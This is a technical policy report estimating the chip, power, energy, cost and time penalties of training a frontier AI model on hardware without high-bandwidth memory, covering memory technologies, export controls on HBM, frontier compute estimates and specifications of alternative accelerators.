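# Estimating the cost and energy penalty of a frontier training run on hardware without high-bandwidth memory

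## What high-bandwidth memory does and why its absence has a price

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of small stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and pass data to it very quickly. Nearly all processors used to train large AI models have it, and three manufacturers produce almost the whole supply. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and some proposals for international AI agreements rely on the small number of producers to track new AI chips. Other kinds of memory include one used in gaming graphics cards, another used in phones, and a third built in small amounts into every processor. How much controls on HBM can achieve depends on how much more it costs to train a large model with one of these alternatives.

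Training is mostly multiplication and addition, and each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. No chip sustains its advertised peak speed through a real run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of that peak a chip achieves in useful arithmetic for the model. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second that performs 400 trillion useful FLOP per second has an MFU of 40%. Much of the added cost of poor memory comes from a lower MFU.

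### One step of training

A large language model is a series of layers, each containing large grids of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At the start of each step, the chips receive a batch of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each layer, a chip reads the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers produced by the previous layer) from memory, multiplies them and writes new activations back. After the last layer, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens.

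The chip then goes through the layers in reverse order, reading the weights and the saved activations again to calculate a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Chips that worked on different parts of the batch average their gradients over the network. Before the next batch starts, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, reads each weight with its gradient and a few running averages, and writes back a new weight.

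Memory needs the capacity to hold the model state (weights, gradients and optimizer values) and the saved activations, and the bandwidth to deliver them fast enough.

The memory bandwidth a chip needs depends on how often it reuses each number it fetches. A layer with a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. The chip must read all 200 megabytes to process one token, and it performs 200 million FLOP, or about one per byte. If it processes 10,000 tokens together, it still reads the weights only once. It also reads 200 megabytes of activations and writes another 200 megabytes, but it performs 2 trillion FLOP, or more than 3,000 per byte. This ratio of FLOP to bytes moved is called arithmetic intensity. Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed when arithmetic intensity is low, and the processor becomes the limit once it is high enough.

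*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this distinction to separate two phases of running a finished model. Reading a prompt handles many tokens at once and is limited by the processor. Writing an answer produces one token at a time and is limited by memory on essentially every current chip. The big multiplications in training resemble the reading of a prompt, which is the main reason to suspect that training might tolerate slower memory better than HBM's reputation suggests. But the optimizer's update and the rescaling of activations between layers do little arithmetic per byte. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, also has the model write large amounts of text (rollouts) for scoring, and this writing is limited by memory.

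Capacity raises a different problem. A frontier model doesn't fit in one chip, so engineers split the run in three ways, usually all at the same time:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts up the grids inside each layer, so that several chips compute one layer together. They have to exchange partial results within every layer, which calls for a very fast network.
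- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip a run of consecutive layers and passes activations down the line. Chips stand idle while the line fills and empties, and that idle time is the pipeline bubble.

When each chip has less memory, engineers must split the model into more pieces, which increases network traffic.

### Four ways to build memory

HBM, GDDR (graphics memory) and LPDDR (low-power memory for phones) are all DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor behind a single transistor. Their cells are similar, and they differ mainly in the wiring between memory and processor. Bandwidth is the number of data connections in that wiring times the speed of each.

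Manufacturers make HBM by running vertical connections through eight or twelve thinned DRAM dies (pieces of silicon circuitry) and bonding the dies in a stack on top of a base die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between one HBM3E stack and its processor, which is far too dense for a circuit board. The stack and the processor therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a layer with extremely fine wiring. The short wires save energy, and because there are so many, none has to be especially fast.

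HBM's drawbacks come from how it is made. The vertical connections take up space, so SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 dies. Bonding errors also compound. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks survive eight bonds and 89% survive twelve, and Patel and colleagues say real yields fall faster than this simple calculation suggests. Heat is hard to remove from a stack, and they name HBM failures as the leading cause of failed GPUs (graphics processors, the usual AI chips) in data centres.

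GDDR needs none of this. A board maker solders single packages around the processor on an ordinary circuit board. Each package has only 32 data connections, so designers run each one at a very high data rate, which uses extra energy. A package holds just a few gigabytes, and only a limited number fit around one processor, so GDDR hardware tends to run short of capacity as well as bandwidth.

LPDDR runs at low voltage to save phone battery power. Its makers stack several dies in a package and connect them with fine wires along the edges, an old and cheap method. LPDDR offers a lot of capacity for the money and uses little energy per bit, but each package has low bandwidth. A designer can add packages to get more bandwidth until the edge of the processor has no room for more connections.

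| One unit of memory | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Capacity (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | about 820 | 16 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 8 | about 2,000 | up to 64 |
| GDDR7 package | 32 | 28 | 112 | 2 to 3 |
| LPDDR5X package | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | up to 32 |

The HBM3 row follows the typical configuration in Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, and the HBM4 row follows the industry standard as reported in Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. A GDDR7 connection runs more than four times as fast as an HBM3 connection, but an HBM3 stack has 32 times as many connections as a GDDR7 chip, which gives it about seven times the bandwidth.

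SRAM, the fourth kind, is part of the processor itself. It needs six transistors to store each bit, so it takes up a lot of silicon, but data travels only a short distance, which makes access extremely fast and keeps energy use low. A chip can hold only a small amount of it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has about 50 megabytes of SRAM in its main shared cache, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill the HBM of 25 such chips or the caches of 40,000. A few companies, Cerebras and Groq among them, have still designed machines around SRAM. They don't need a memory supplier for it, because the factory that makes the processor makes the SRAM in the same process.

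HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as DDR5, the standard server memory, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), which expected the multiple to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. The gap narrowed because ordinary DRAM was in short supply. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts HBM near price parity with conventional DRAM, although HBM costs about three times as much to make. By TrendForce's estimate, makers have earned more from a wafer of DDR5 server memory than from a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. Part of this may be a lag, because HBM makers set their prices annually. Still, estimating the cost of HBM-free hardware from 2024 prices will overstate the savings on memory.

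### Why HBM looks like a good place for a control

Few companies can make HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded shares of HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. The same three companies lead in DRAM as a whole, where the Chinese company CXMT already has a 10% share. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) found no Chinese company producing HBM in volume.

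Packaging is a second bottleneck in the supply of HBM. Memory companies make the stacks, and another company joins them to the processor. For the leading AI chips, that company is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which uses a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't achieve wiring as dense as CoWoS does. Because the stacks are a separate product before this step, a government can restrict them separately.

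A limit on HBM would fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a limit on advanced processors would also affect phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Phones and PCs take most of the rest of those dies. Memory is also the most expensive part of AI chips, making up 63% of these four companies' spending on chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

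The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, acted on this reasoning in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It argued that a fast processor can't reach its full capability without equally fast memory, and that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM. Sellers now need a licence to ship HBM stacks to China and a group of other countries, or to companies with headquarters there, and the bureau presumes denial for those companies. The rule applies to the two South Korean makers because they use American manufacturing equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. The ban on shipping standalone HBM to China was still in force in November 2026, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*.

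The rule covers only HBM stacks shipped on their own. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the separate controls on finished chips. The bureau set the rule's technical threshold, a limit on bandwidth per unit of area, to cover HBM but exclude ordinary consumer memory such as GDDR and LPDDR.

Plans for international agreements have a similar gap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying limits on AI development. They judge that inspectors could track every new AI chip today, because so few companies make HBM, do the advanced packaging, or supply the most advanced chipmaking machines. But they cover only AI accelerators and leave open whether anyone could break an agreement by using consumer GPUs, which mostly have GDDR memory.

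### The question and its five answers

A control on HBM constrains a state only if training without HBM is expensive. If a training run on graphics cards cost 10% more, a state that lost access to HBM would lose very little, and inspectors would be wrong to focus on HBM. If it cost fifty times more, a control on HBM would be about as strong as anyone could hope for. The usual argument for a large penalty is that processors without HBM would sit idle waiting for data. CSIS argues that no frontier company could tolerate processors that are idle 90% of the time for this reason, but the 90% is an illustration, not a measurement of training. Frontier companies all choose HBM, which shows only that it is the best buy for companies that are free to buy it, while a state under an embargo must choose between second-best hardware and no run at all.

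To put a number on the difference, take the quantity of interest for a run on HBM-free hardware and divide it by the same quantity for the HBM baseline, meaning the same run, with the same total FLOP, on chips that have HBM. The result is a penalty ratio. There are five worth having: chips, power (megawatts), energy (megawatt-hours), money and time. Two relations tie them together:

energy ratio = power ratio × time ratio

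chip ratio × time ratio = useful speed of one HBM chip ÷ useful speed of one HBM-free chip

Useful speed is peak speed times MFU. A slower chip can therefore be made up for with more chips or with more days, and the choice changes most of the other ratios. Take an invented HBM-free chip that does a third of the useful work of the baseline chip, draws half the power and costs a fifth as much:

| Penalty ratio | Run finishes in the same time | Run uses the same number of chips |
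|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3 | 1 |
| Power | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Money (chips only) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Time | 1 | 3 |

Training without high-bandwidth memory takes three times as many chips to meet the same deadline, but those chips cost 40% less in total, before networking and electricity. The change can also make a cluster easier or harder to detect. By the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A 12-megawatt baseline cluster would grow to 18 megawatts if its owner kept the deadline, but would shrink to 6 megawatts, which satellites may miss, if the owner could wait three times as long.

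## Define the training run and the HBM baseline

Every penalty ratio divides by the HBM baseline, so the estimate starts by specifying a training run and the HBM chip it runs on.

### From model size to chip count

To process one token, a chip multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass adds 4 more, 2 to find the gradient of the weight itself and 2 to work out how the error depends on the layer before, for a total of 6 FLOP per weight per token:

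training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process a given token. The distinction matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, so putting all 671 billion into the formula would overstate the compute eighteenfold. All 671 billion must still be held in memory, so a mixture of experts needs a lot of memory for the arithmetic it does, which is a problem for anyone short of memory.

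Meta's Llama 3.1, which isn't a mixture of experts, provides an easy check of the formula. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6e25 FLOP (36 followed by 24 zeros), and Epoch AI lists 3.8e25. The formula omits the arithmetic of attention, the part of a layer that compares each token with earlier ones, so it underestimates the compute for models trained on very long texts. It also omits recomputation. Engineers short of memory often discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds as much as 2 FLOP per weight. By convention, this extra work doesn't count as useful, so it lowers MFU.

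A cluster's useful output is the number of chips times the useful speed of each, times the length of the run. Rearranged:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × MFU × seconds)

### How big a frontier run is in late 2026

Leading developers now seldom publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate training compute from other evidence. Epoch AI uses the number of chips and the length of the run when it can find them. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for one of those models, DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high.

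The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year according to the same summary, so there has almost certainly been a larger run since.

The best-documented candidate for a larger run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in "NVLink72" racks, each of which holds 72 GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) thought this far more likely to mean 100,000 GPUs in about 1,400 racks than 100,000 racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI's own account confirms the smaller figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the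 company described its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also spoke of GPUs.

OpenAI's chip count doesn't give the total FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the New York Times put Astra at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 1e27. Parekh adds that the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates, so the figure doesn't independently confirm them.

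Running the chip formula in reverse gives a rough check. Nvidia rates each GPU in its GB200 NVL72, the first Grace Blackwell rack, at 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% MFU, 100,000 of them do 1e20 useful FLOP per second and reach 1e27 in 116 days. The unofficial tracking page *GPT-6* dates Astra's pretraining, the long first phase on ordinary text, to roughly January through July 2026. If all the chips worked for 180 days, they would do about 1.6e27 FLOP. The actual total could be higher if OpenAI used shorter numbers, or lower if some chips joined late or spent time on other jobs.

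The growth trend leaves the estimate just as uncertain. A fivefold yearly increase from Grok 4 gives about 3e27 by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimated it at 6.4e25 from benchmark scores. The same yearly increase from GPT-4.5 gives about 7e26. So 1e27 is a reasonable figure for Astra, and if it's wrong, it is more likely too low than too high.

Two targets, 5e26 and 1e27 FLOP, cover this range well enough. The first matches the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, and the second represents the frontier in late 2026. Both will soon be out of date. Huang promised in his post another 400,000 GPUs, which could do about 3.5e27 FLOP in 100 days on the same assumptions. The penalty ratios depend much less on the target than the chip counts do. Doubling the compute doubles the number of chips needed both with and without HBM, so the ratio changes only if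 the larger cluster loses more efficiency on one kind of hardware than on the other.

Both targets cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* draws the same boundary and notes that experiments add a great deal to spending, with OpenAI's research computing bill going from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A state building a frontier model without HBM would have to run its experiments without it too, so the cost of the final run understates the cost of the whole programme.

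### How long the run lasts

For a fixed amount of compute, the number of chips needed is inversely proportional to the length of the run. We assume 100 days, a round number that is, if anything, a little short. Epoch AI reports that many training runs now exceed 100 days, and found in a separate analysis that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

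This growth has an economic limit. A developer with a fixed finish date gets more days of computing by starting earlier, but has to commit to older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and cheaper hardware a factor of 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

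A state cut off from better chips would have less reason to rush a training run. If its hardware stopped improving while algorithms still improved threefold a year, the best run length would rise to nearly 11 months. A run that long needs less than a third of the chips that a 100-day run does, which helps a state with slow hardware, but the state would have to wait most of a year for its model.

### The baseline calculation

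Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more HBM and faster HBM. Its peak speed for 16-bit numbers is 989.5 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), and its power limit is 700 watts. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. For the 5e26 target at 40% MFU:

useful work per chip = 989.5e12 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 = 3.42e21 FLOP

chips = 5e26 ÷ 3.42e21 = about 146,000

chip power = 146,000 × 700 watts = about 102 megawatts

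According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The baseline run would use about a fifth of that capacity for 100 days. The 102 megawatts is the power limit of the chips alone, excluding the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

The 40% MFU is the least certain number in the calculation. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1, so 40% is reasonable for a well-run cluster using 16-bit numbers, but a cluster many times larger could do worse. The run needs 195,000 chips at 30% and 117,000 at 50%. Reinforcement learning would lower the average, because chips achieve a much lower MFU when generating rollouts.

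The H200 is also out of date as a picture of the frontier. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, Astra's predecessor, on GB200 NVL72 systems, and the company used Blackwell NVL72 racks with up to 8,192 GPUs for its entries in the latest round of MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test, as NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes. A GB200 GPU has about two and a half times the H200's peak speed and a power limit of about 1,200 watts. With the same 100 days and the same 40%, the two chips compare as follows:

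| HBM chip | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Chip power (megawatts) | Chip energy (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 5e26 | 146,000 | 102 | 246,000 |
| H200 | 1e27 | 292,000 | 205 | 491,000 |
| GB200 | 5e26 | 58,000 | 69 | 167,000 |
| GB200 | 1e27 | 116,000 | 139 | 333,000 |

The 116,000 GPUs in the bottom row are close to the number OpenAI says it used for Astra. The power is also plausible. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs had passed 100 megawatts before Astra and that the power demand of frontier runs was growing 2.2-fold a year. It expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

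### What shorter numbers change

Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. A GB200 GPU has a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 5,000 at 8 bits (FP8) and 10,000 at 4 bits (FP4). Only the big multiplications speed up this much. The optimizer's update, the rescaling between layers and much of the network traffic take about as long as they do at 16 bits, so FP8 cuts the number of chips needed by less than half, and FP4 by less than three quarters.

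Suppose that the big multiplications take up 80% of the time in a 16-bit run. FP8 halves that part, and the whole run then takes 60% as long (0.20 + 0.40). FP4 cuts it to a quarter, and the run takes 40% as long. For the 5e26 target in 100 days:

| Arithmetic on GB200 | Peak (TFLOP/s) | MFU against that peak | Chips | Chip power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40% | 58,000 | 69 |
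| 8-bit | 5,000 | 33% | 35,000 | 42 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 25% | 23,000 | 28 |

The MFU falls even though the run gets faster, because the peak throughput in its denominator rises by more than the run's speed. Applying the 40% from a 16-bit run to an FP4 peak gives 14,000 chips, which is too few by more than a third.

The 80% is an assumption, and the table doesn't account for one risk of shorter number formats. They round more coarsely, so the same number of FLOPs may produce a worse model. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the multiplications in V3 without much apparent harm, but FP4 has a shorter track record. The H200 also supports FP8, which would reduce the number needed for this run to about 88,000, but it has no fast FP4 mode.

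Using fewer bits per number probably also makes slow memory more of a handicap, because the multiplications take less time and the parts of the run that wait on memory make up a larger share of the run time.

### How a comparison goes wrong

Take an invented graphics card without HBM, with a peak of 200 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 400 at 8 bits. At 30% MFU it does 60 TFLOP/s of useful work in 16-bit training, against 396 for the H200. Depending on what an analyst sets beside what, the same card looks either nearly competitive or hopeless:

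| Comparison | Cards needed to replace one HBM chip |
|---|---|
| Card at 8 bits with its "sparse" peak, H200 at 16 bits | 1.6 |
| Card at 8 bits, H200 at 16 bits | 3.3 |
| Card and H200, both at 16 bits | 6.6 |
| Card and GB200, both at 16 bits | 17 |
| Card at 16 bits, GB200 at 8 bits | 28 |

The right peak speed for the H200 in ordinary training is the dense figure, 989.5 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The headline figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s is "sparse". Nvidia's recent chips can skip half the multiplications in a grid if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and Nvidia often advertises this doubled speed in its specification sheets. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so using the sparse figure would wrongly halve the baseline to 73,000 chips.

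Comparing two chips at different precisions is a mistake if both could have used the same format. But if the card has no fast 8-bit mode, comparing it with a GB200 running at 8 bits shows a real disadvantage, though not one caused by the memory.

The ratio also depends on the age of the baseline chip. The H200 and GB200 both have HBM, yet replacing the H200 with the GB200 as the baseline raises the card's ratio from 6.6 to 17, almost entirely because the GB200's processor is faster. To isolate the effect of HBM, an analyst should compare processors of about the same generation at the same precision. The right baseline for estimating how far an embargoed state would fall behind OpenAI is whatever OpenAI uses now. This second comparison will nearly always give a larger number, but not all of it should be attributed to controls on HBM, because controls on advanced processors account for much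 of it.

Comparing the rental price of H200s with the purchase price of graphics cards can inflate the cost penalty more than tenfold. The rental price covers the 100 days of the run and includes electricity, the building and the owner's profit. The purchase price excludes those costs but covers the card's whole life. If a card lasts four years, a 100-day run uses about 7% of that life. A state under embargo probably has to buy its cards, and whether it should count their full price as a cost of one run depends on how it will use them afterwards.

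Finishing the 5e26 run in 100 days would take about 965,000 of the invented cards. With 146,000 cards, as many chips as in the H200 baseline, the run would last 660 days, about twice the 11 months that make sense for a state whose chips aren't improving. Finishing in 11 months would take roughly 290,000 cards.

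## Choose the hardware and put its specifications on one footing

Real chips can now replace the invented graphics card, but their makers quote speeds and connections in ways that don't match.

The speed to look for is the dense rate for 16-bit floating-point numbers, with the results added up in 32 bits. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and a 16-bit running total would lose the small ones to rounding. Some chips do the 32-bit addition at only half speed. Makers of chips for running finished models often advertise a speed in INT8, which stores whole numbers, while 8-bit training uses FP8, a floating-point format with a much wider range. Qualcomm's older Cloud AI 100 Ultra does 870 trillion INT8 operations per second but only 288 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. A correct number can also be mistaken for a different rating, since 1,979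 TFLOP/s is both the H200's dense speed at 8 bits and its sparse speed at 16.

Bandwidth figures for connections between chips also follow different conventions. Nvidia quotes NVLink, its direct connection between GPUs, as the sum of both directions, while engineers usually quote PCIe, the standard slot on a computer's main board, in one direction. This report counts both directions, so the 64 gigabytes per second of a PCIe 5.0 slot becomes 128.

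| Chip | Memory | 16-bit / FP8 (dense TFLOP/s) | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Watts | Process node | Built to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 989.5 / 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 | 4 nm | train and run |
| Nvidia A100 | HBM2E | 312 / none | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 | 7 nm | train and run |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | 503.8 / 1,007.6 | 96 | 1.8 | 128 | 600 | 4 nm | draw graphics, run |
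| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 209.5 / 419 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 | 575 | 4 nm | play games |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | GDDR7 | – | 128 | about 2 | – | – | 3 nm | run |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | – | 160 | – | – | – | – | run |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR | – | 768 | – | – | – | – | run |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | GDDR6 | 372 / 745 | 32 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 300 | 6 nm | train and run |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | GDDR6 | 100 / none | 48 | 0.8 | 240 | 450 | – | train and run |
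| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | LPDDR5 | 96 / none | 48 | 0.6 | 200 | 250 | 7 nm | train and run |
| Baidu Kunlun 2 | GDDR6 | 128 / none | 32 | 0.5 | up to 200 | about 150 | 7 nm | train and run |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | stacked DRAM | 520 / – | – | 6.4 | 900 | – | 14 nm | train and run |

The ratings of the first four chips come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a small language model on RTX 5090s and takes the speeds from Nvidia's documentation. The DF1000's row repeats its maker's claims. The other rows give commonly quoted launch ratings and are the least certain in the table. A dash means there is no reliable figure. Makers revise chips before selling them, so an estimate that depends on one of these rows should start from the current data sheet.

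Memory bandwidth alone doesn't distinguish graphics cards from training chips. The two RTX cards each have 1.8 terabytes per second, nearly as much as the A100, which AI companies used to train many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX is the closest thing to a large AI processor that a leading company designed around GDDR from the start. Nvidia announced it in September 2025 for release at the end of 2026. The chip was meant for reading long prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and Nvidia hadn't offered it for training. In March 2026 Nvidia promoted a chip based on Groq's SRAM design for its Rubin racks instead, and it appears to have postponed or shelved the CPX.

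Intel and Qualcomm chose LPDDR for its capacity. Both designed their chips to run finished models. Running a model requires no gradients or optimizer values and much less traffic between chips than training does. Anyone training on these chips would have to write much of the software and might find the links between them too slow. Tenstorrent sells its chips for both training and running models, and it builds Ethernet ports into the processor, so its chips have fast links despite their slow memory.

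The three older Chinese chips show that companies have already sold GDDR and LPDDR hardware for training. It takes 8 to 10 such chips to match the peak speed of one H200, but they date from 2021 to 2023. It takes 2.4 to 3.3 to match one A100, which uses a 7 nm process, as two of the three do.

### Product limits and memory limits

The H200 has 4.7 times the peak speed of the RTX 5090, but most of that difference is unrelated to the RTX 5090's use of GDDR memory.

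Luo and colleagues point out that Nvidia limits the 5090 to half its real speed when the card adds up results in 32 bits. The ratings reflect this limit. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes the RTX PRO 6000 four times as fast, which is the normal gain, but makes the 5090 eight times as fast because the limit doesn't apply at 4 bits. Without the limit, the 5090 would reach 419 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the H200's lead would shrink to a factor of 2.4.

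The RTX PRO 6000 is a better guide to what GDDR hardware can do. It uses the same processor design as the 5090, but with more circuits enabled, a higher clock speed and no halving of matrix throughput. Two of them match the throughput of one H200. Even that gap exists mostly because a graphics chip uses part of its area for drawing images, which leaves less room for matrix-multiplication circuits.

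The 5090's small memory is also partly a product decision. The 5090 and the PRO 6000 both have 512 data connections to memory, enough for 16 GDDR7 packages at one per channel. Nvidia puts 16 2-gigabyte packages on the 5090, for 32 gigabytes. It puts 32 3-gigabyte packages on the PRO 6000, using both sides of the board and two packages per channel, for 96 gigabytes at the same bandwidth.

Then there are the links. Neither card has NVLink, so their chips exchange data at 128 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia's driver makes this worse on the 5090 by preventing cards in the same server from writing directly to each other's memory. Data has to go through the server's main memory, which means copying it twice. Luo and colleagues modified the driver and measured the difference:

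| Measurement on RTX 5090s | Nvidia's driver | Modified driver |
|---|---|---|
| One-way speed between two cards (GB/s) | 31.5 | 56 |
| Delay before data arrives (microseconds) | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaging gradients across 8 cards (GB/s) | 14.75 | 27.34 |

A second restriction stops the cards from sending data straight to the network. Removing it raised the speed of averaging across 24 cards in three servers from about 8.9 to 19.9 gigabytes per second. Both restrictions were in software, so a capable state could remove them as this university group did, but it could not add NVLink through software.

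Which of these limits belong in a penalty ratio depends on where the hardware comes from. If a state buys or smuggles 5090s, the ratio should include the halved speed and the missing links as well as the effect of GDDR. A state that designs its own chips can use GDDR without having to accept the other two limits, so using the 5090 to represent GDDR in general overstates how many chips a run needs.

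Nvidia halved the 5090's arithmetic speed without reducing its memory bandwidth, which also makes GDDR look better in one respect. At 1.8 terabytes per second, the 5090 can do 116 FLOP for each byte its memory delivers, compared with 206 for the H200, so it has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. Without the halving, the 5090's figure would be 233. A 5090 may therefore achieve a high MFU that a faster GDDR chip couldn't match, so an analyst who corrects the peak speed upward can't simply keep the measured MFU.

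### The DF1000

Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up backed by state funds and large Chinese technology companies, launched the DF1000 on 13 July 2026. According to the company's specifications, reported in *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026), it is a 14 nm processor with 520 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of link bandwidth. It would have 53% of the H200's peak speed and 33% more memory bandwidth, on a manufacturing process several generations older.

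The bandwidth comes from putting the memory on top of the processor. 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) describes the method as hybrid bonding of whole wafers. The factory presses a wafer of DRAM against a wafer of processors so that their metal pads fuse, without the solder bumps used in ordinary stacking. According to 爱集微's *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026), this reduces the distance between connections from tens of micrometres to less than one. GDDR and HBM send their data through the edge of the processor, but bonded memory can use the processor's whole face, so many slow connections can add up to high bandwidth. Mujtaba's *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) reports that the company claims ten times as many vertical connections as conventional designs and five times the bandwidth for the same capacity.

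The company displayed the DF1000 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, but the launch reports describe no independent test and no completed training run. 快科技's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) calls the 520 TFLOP/s "measured" but doesn't say who measured it or how. The 33,000 TFLOP/s quoted for a 64-chip system is just 64 times 520, rounded, so it doesn't measure how well the chips work together.

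ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026) also reports a claimed speed of 500 tokens per second on Meta's Llama 3 70B. One chip generating one answer with 16-bit weights could reach only about 46 tokens per second, because it has to read all 70 billion weights for each token. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 6.4 terabytes per second. The company must have used several chips, lower-precision weights or many answers at once, and nobody can use the figure to check the bandwidth without knowing which.

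Reports also conflict on whether the chip is available and whether it is meant for training. Chen reported that the company expected to start shipping by the end of 2026. Four days after the launch, staff at the company's stand said mass-production deliveries had already begun, according to 红星资本局's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) says the next generation is the one designed for training, but also quotes the founder, Wei Shaojun, saying that the current chips focus on training.

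These reports omit memory capacity, power and 8-bit speed. Capacity could be a serious weakness, because a layer of DRAM on top of a processor can't be larger than the processor. A layer covering 800 square millimetres, roughly the largest die that current machines can print in one piece, would hold about 30 gigabytes at the density of SK Hynix's DDR4 dies. 快科技 describes the DF1000 as three layers. If two are DRAM, a die that size would have about 60 gigabytes, and probably less because the vertical connections take up space.

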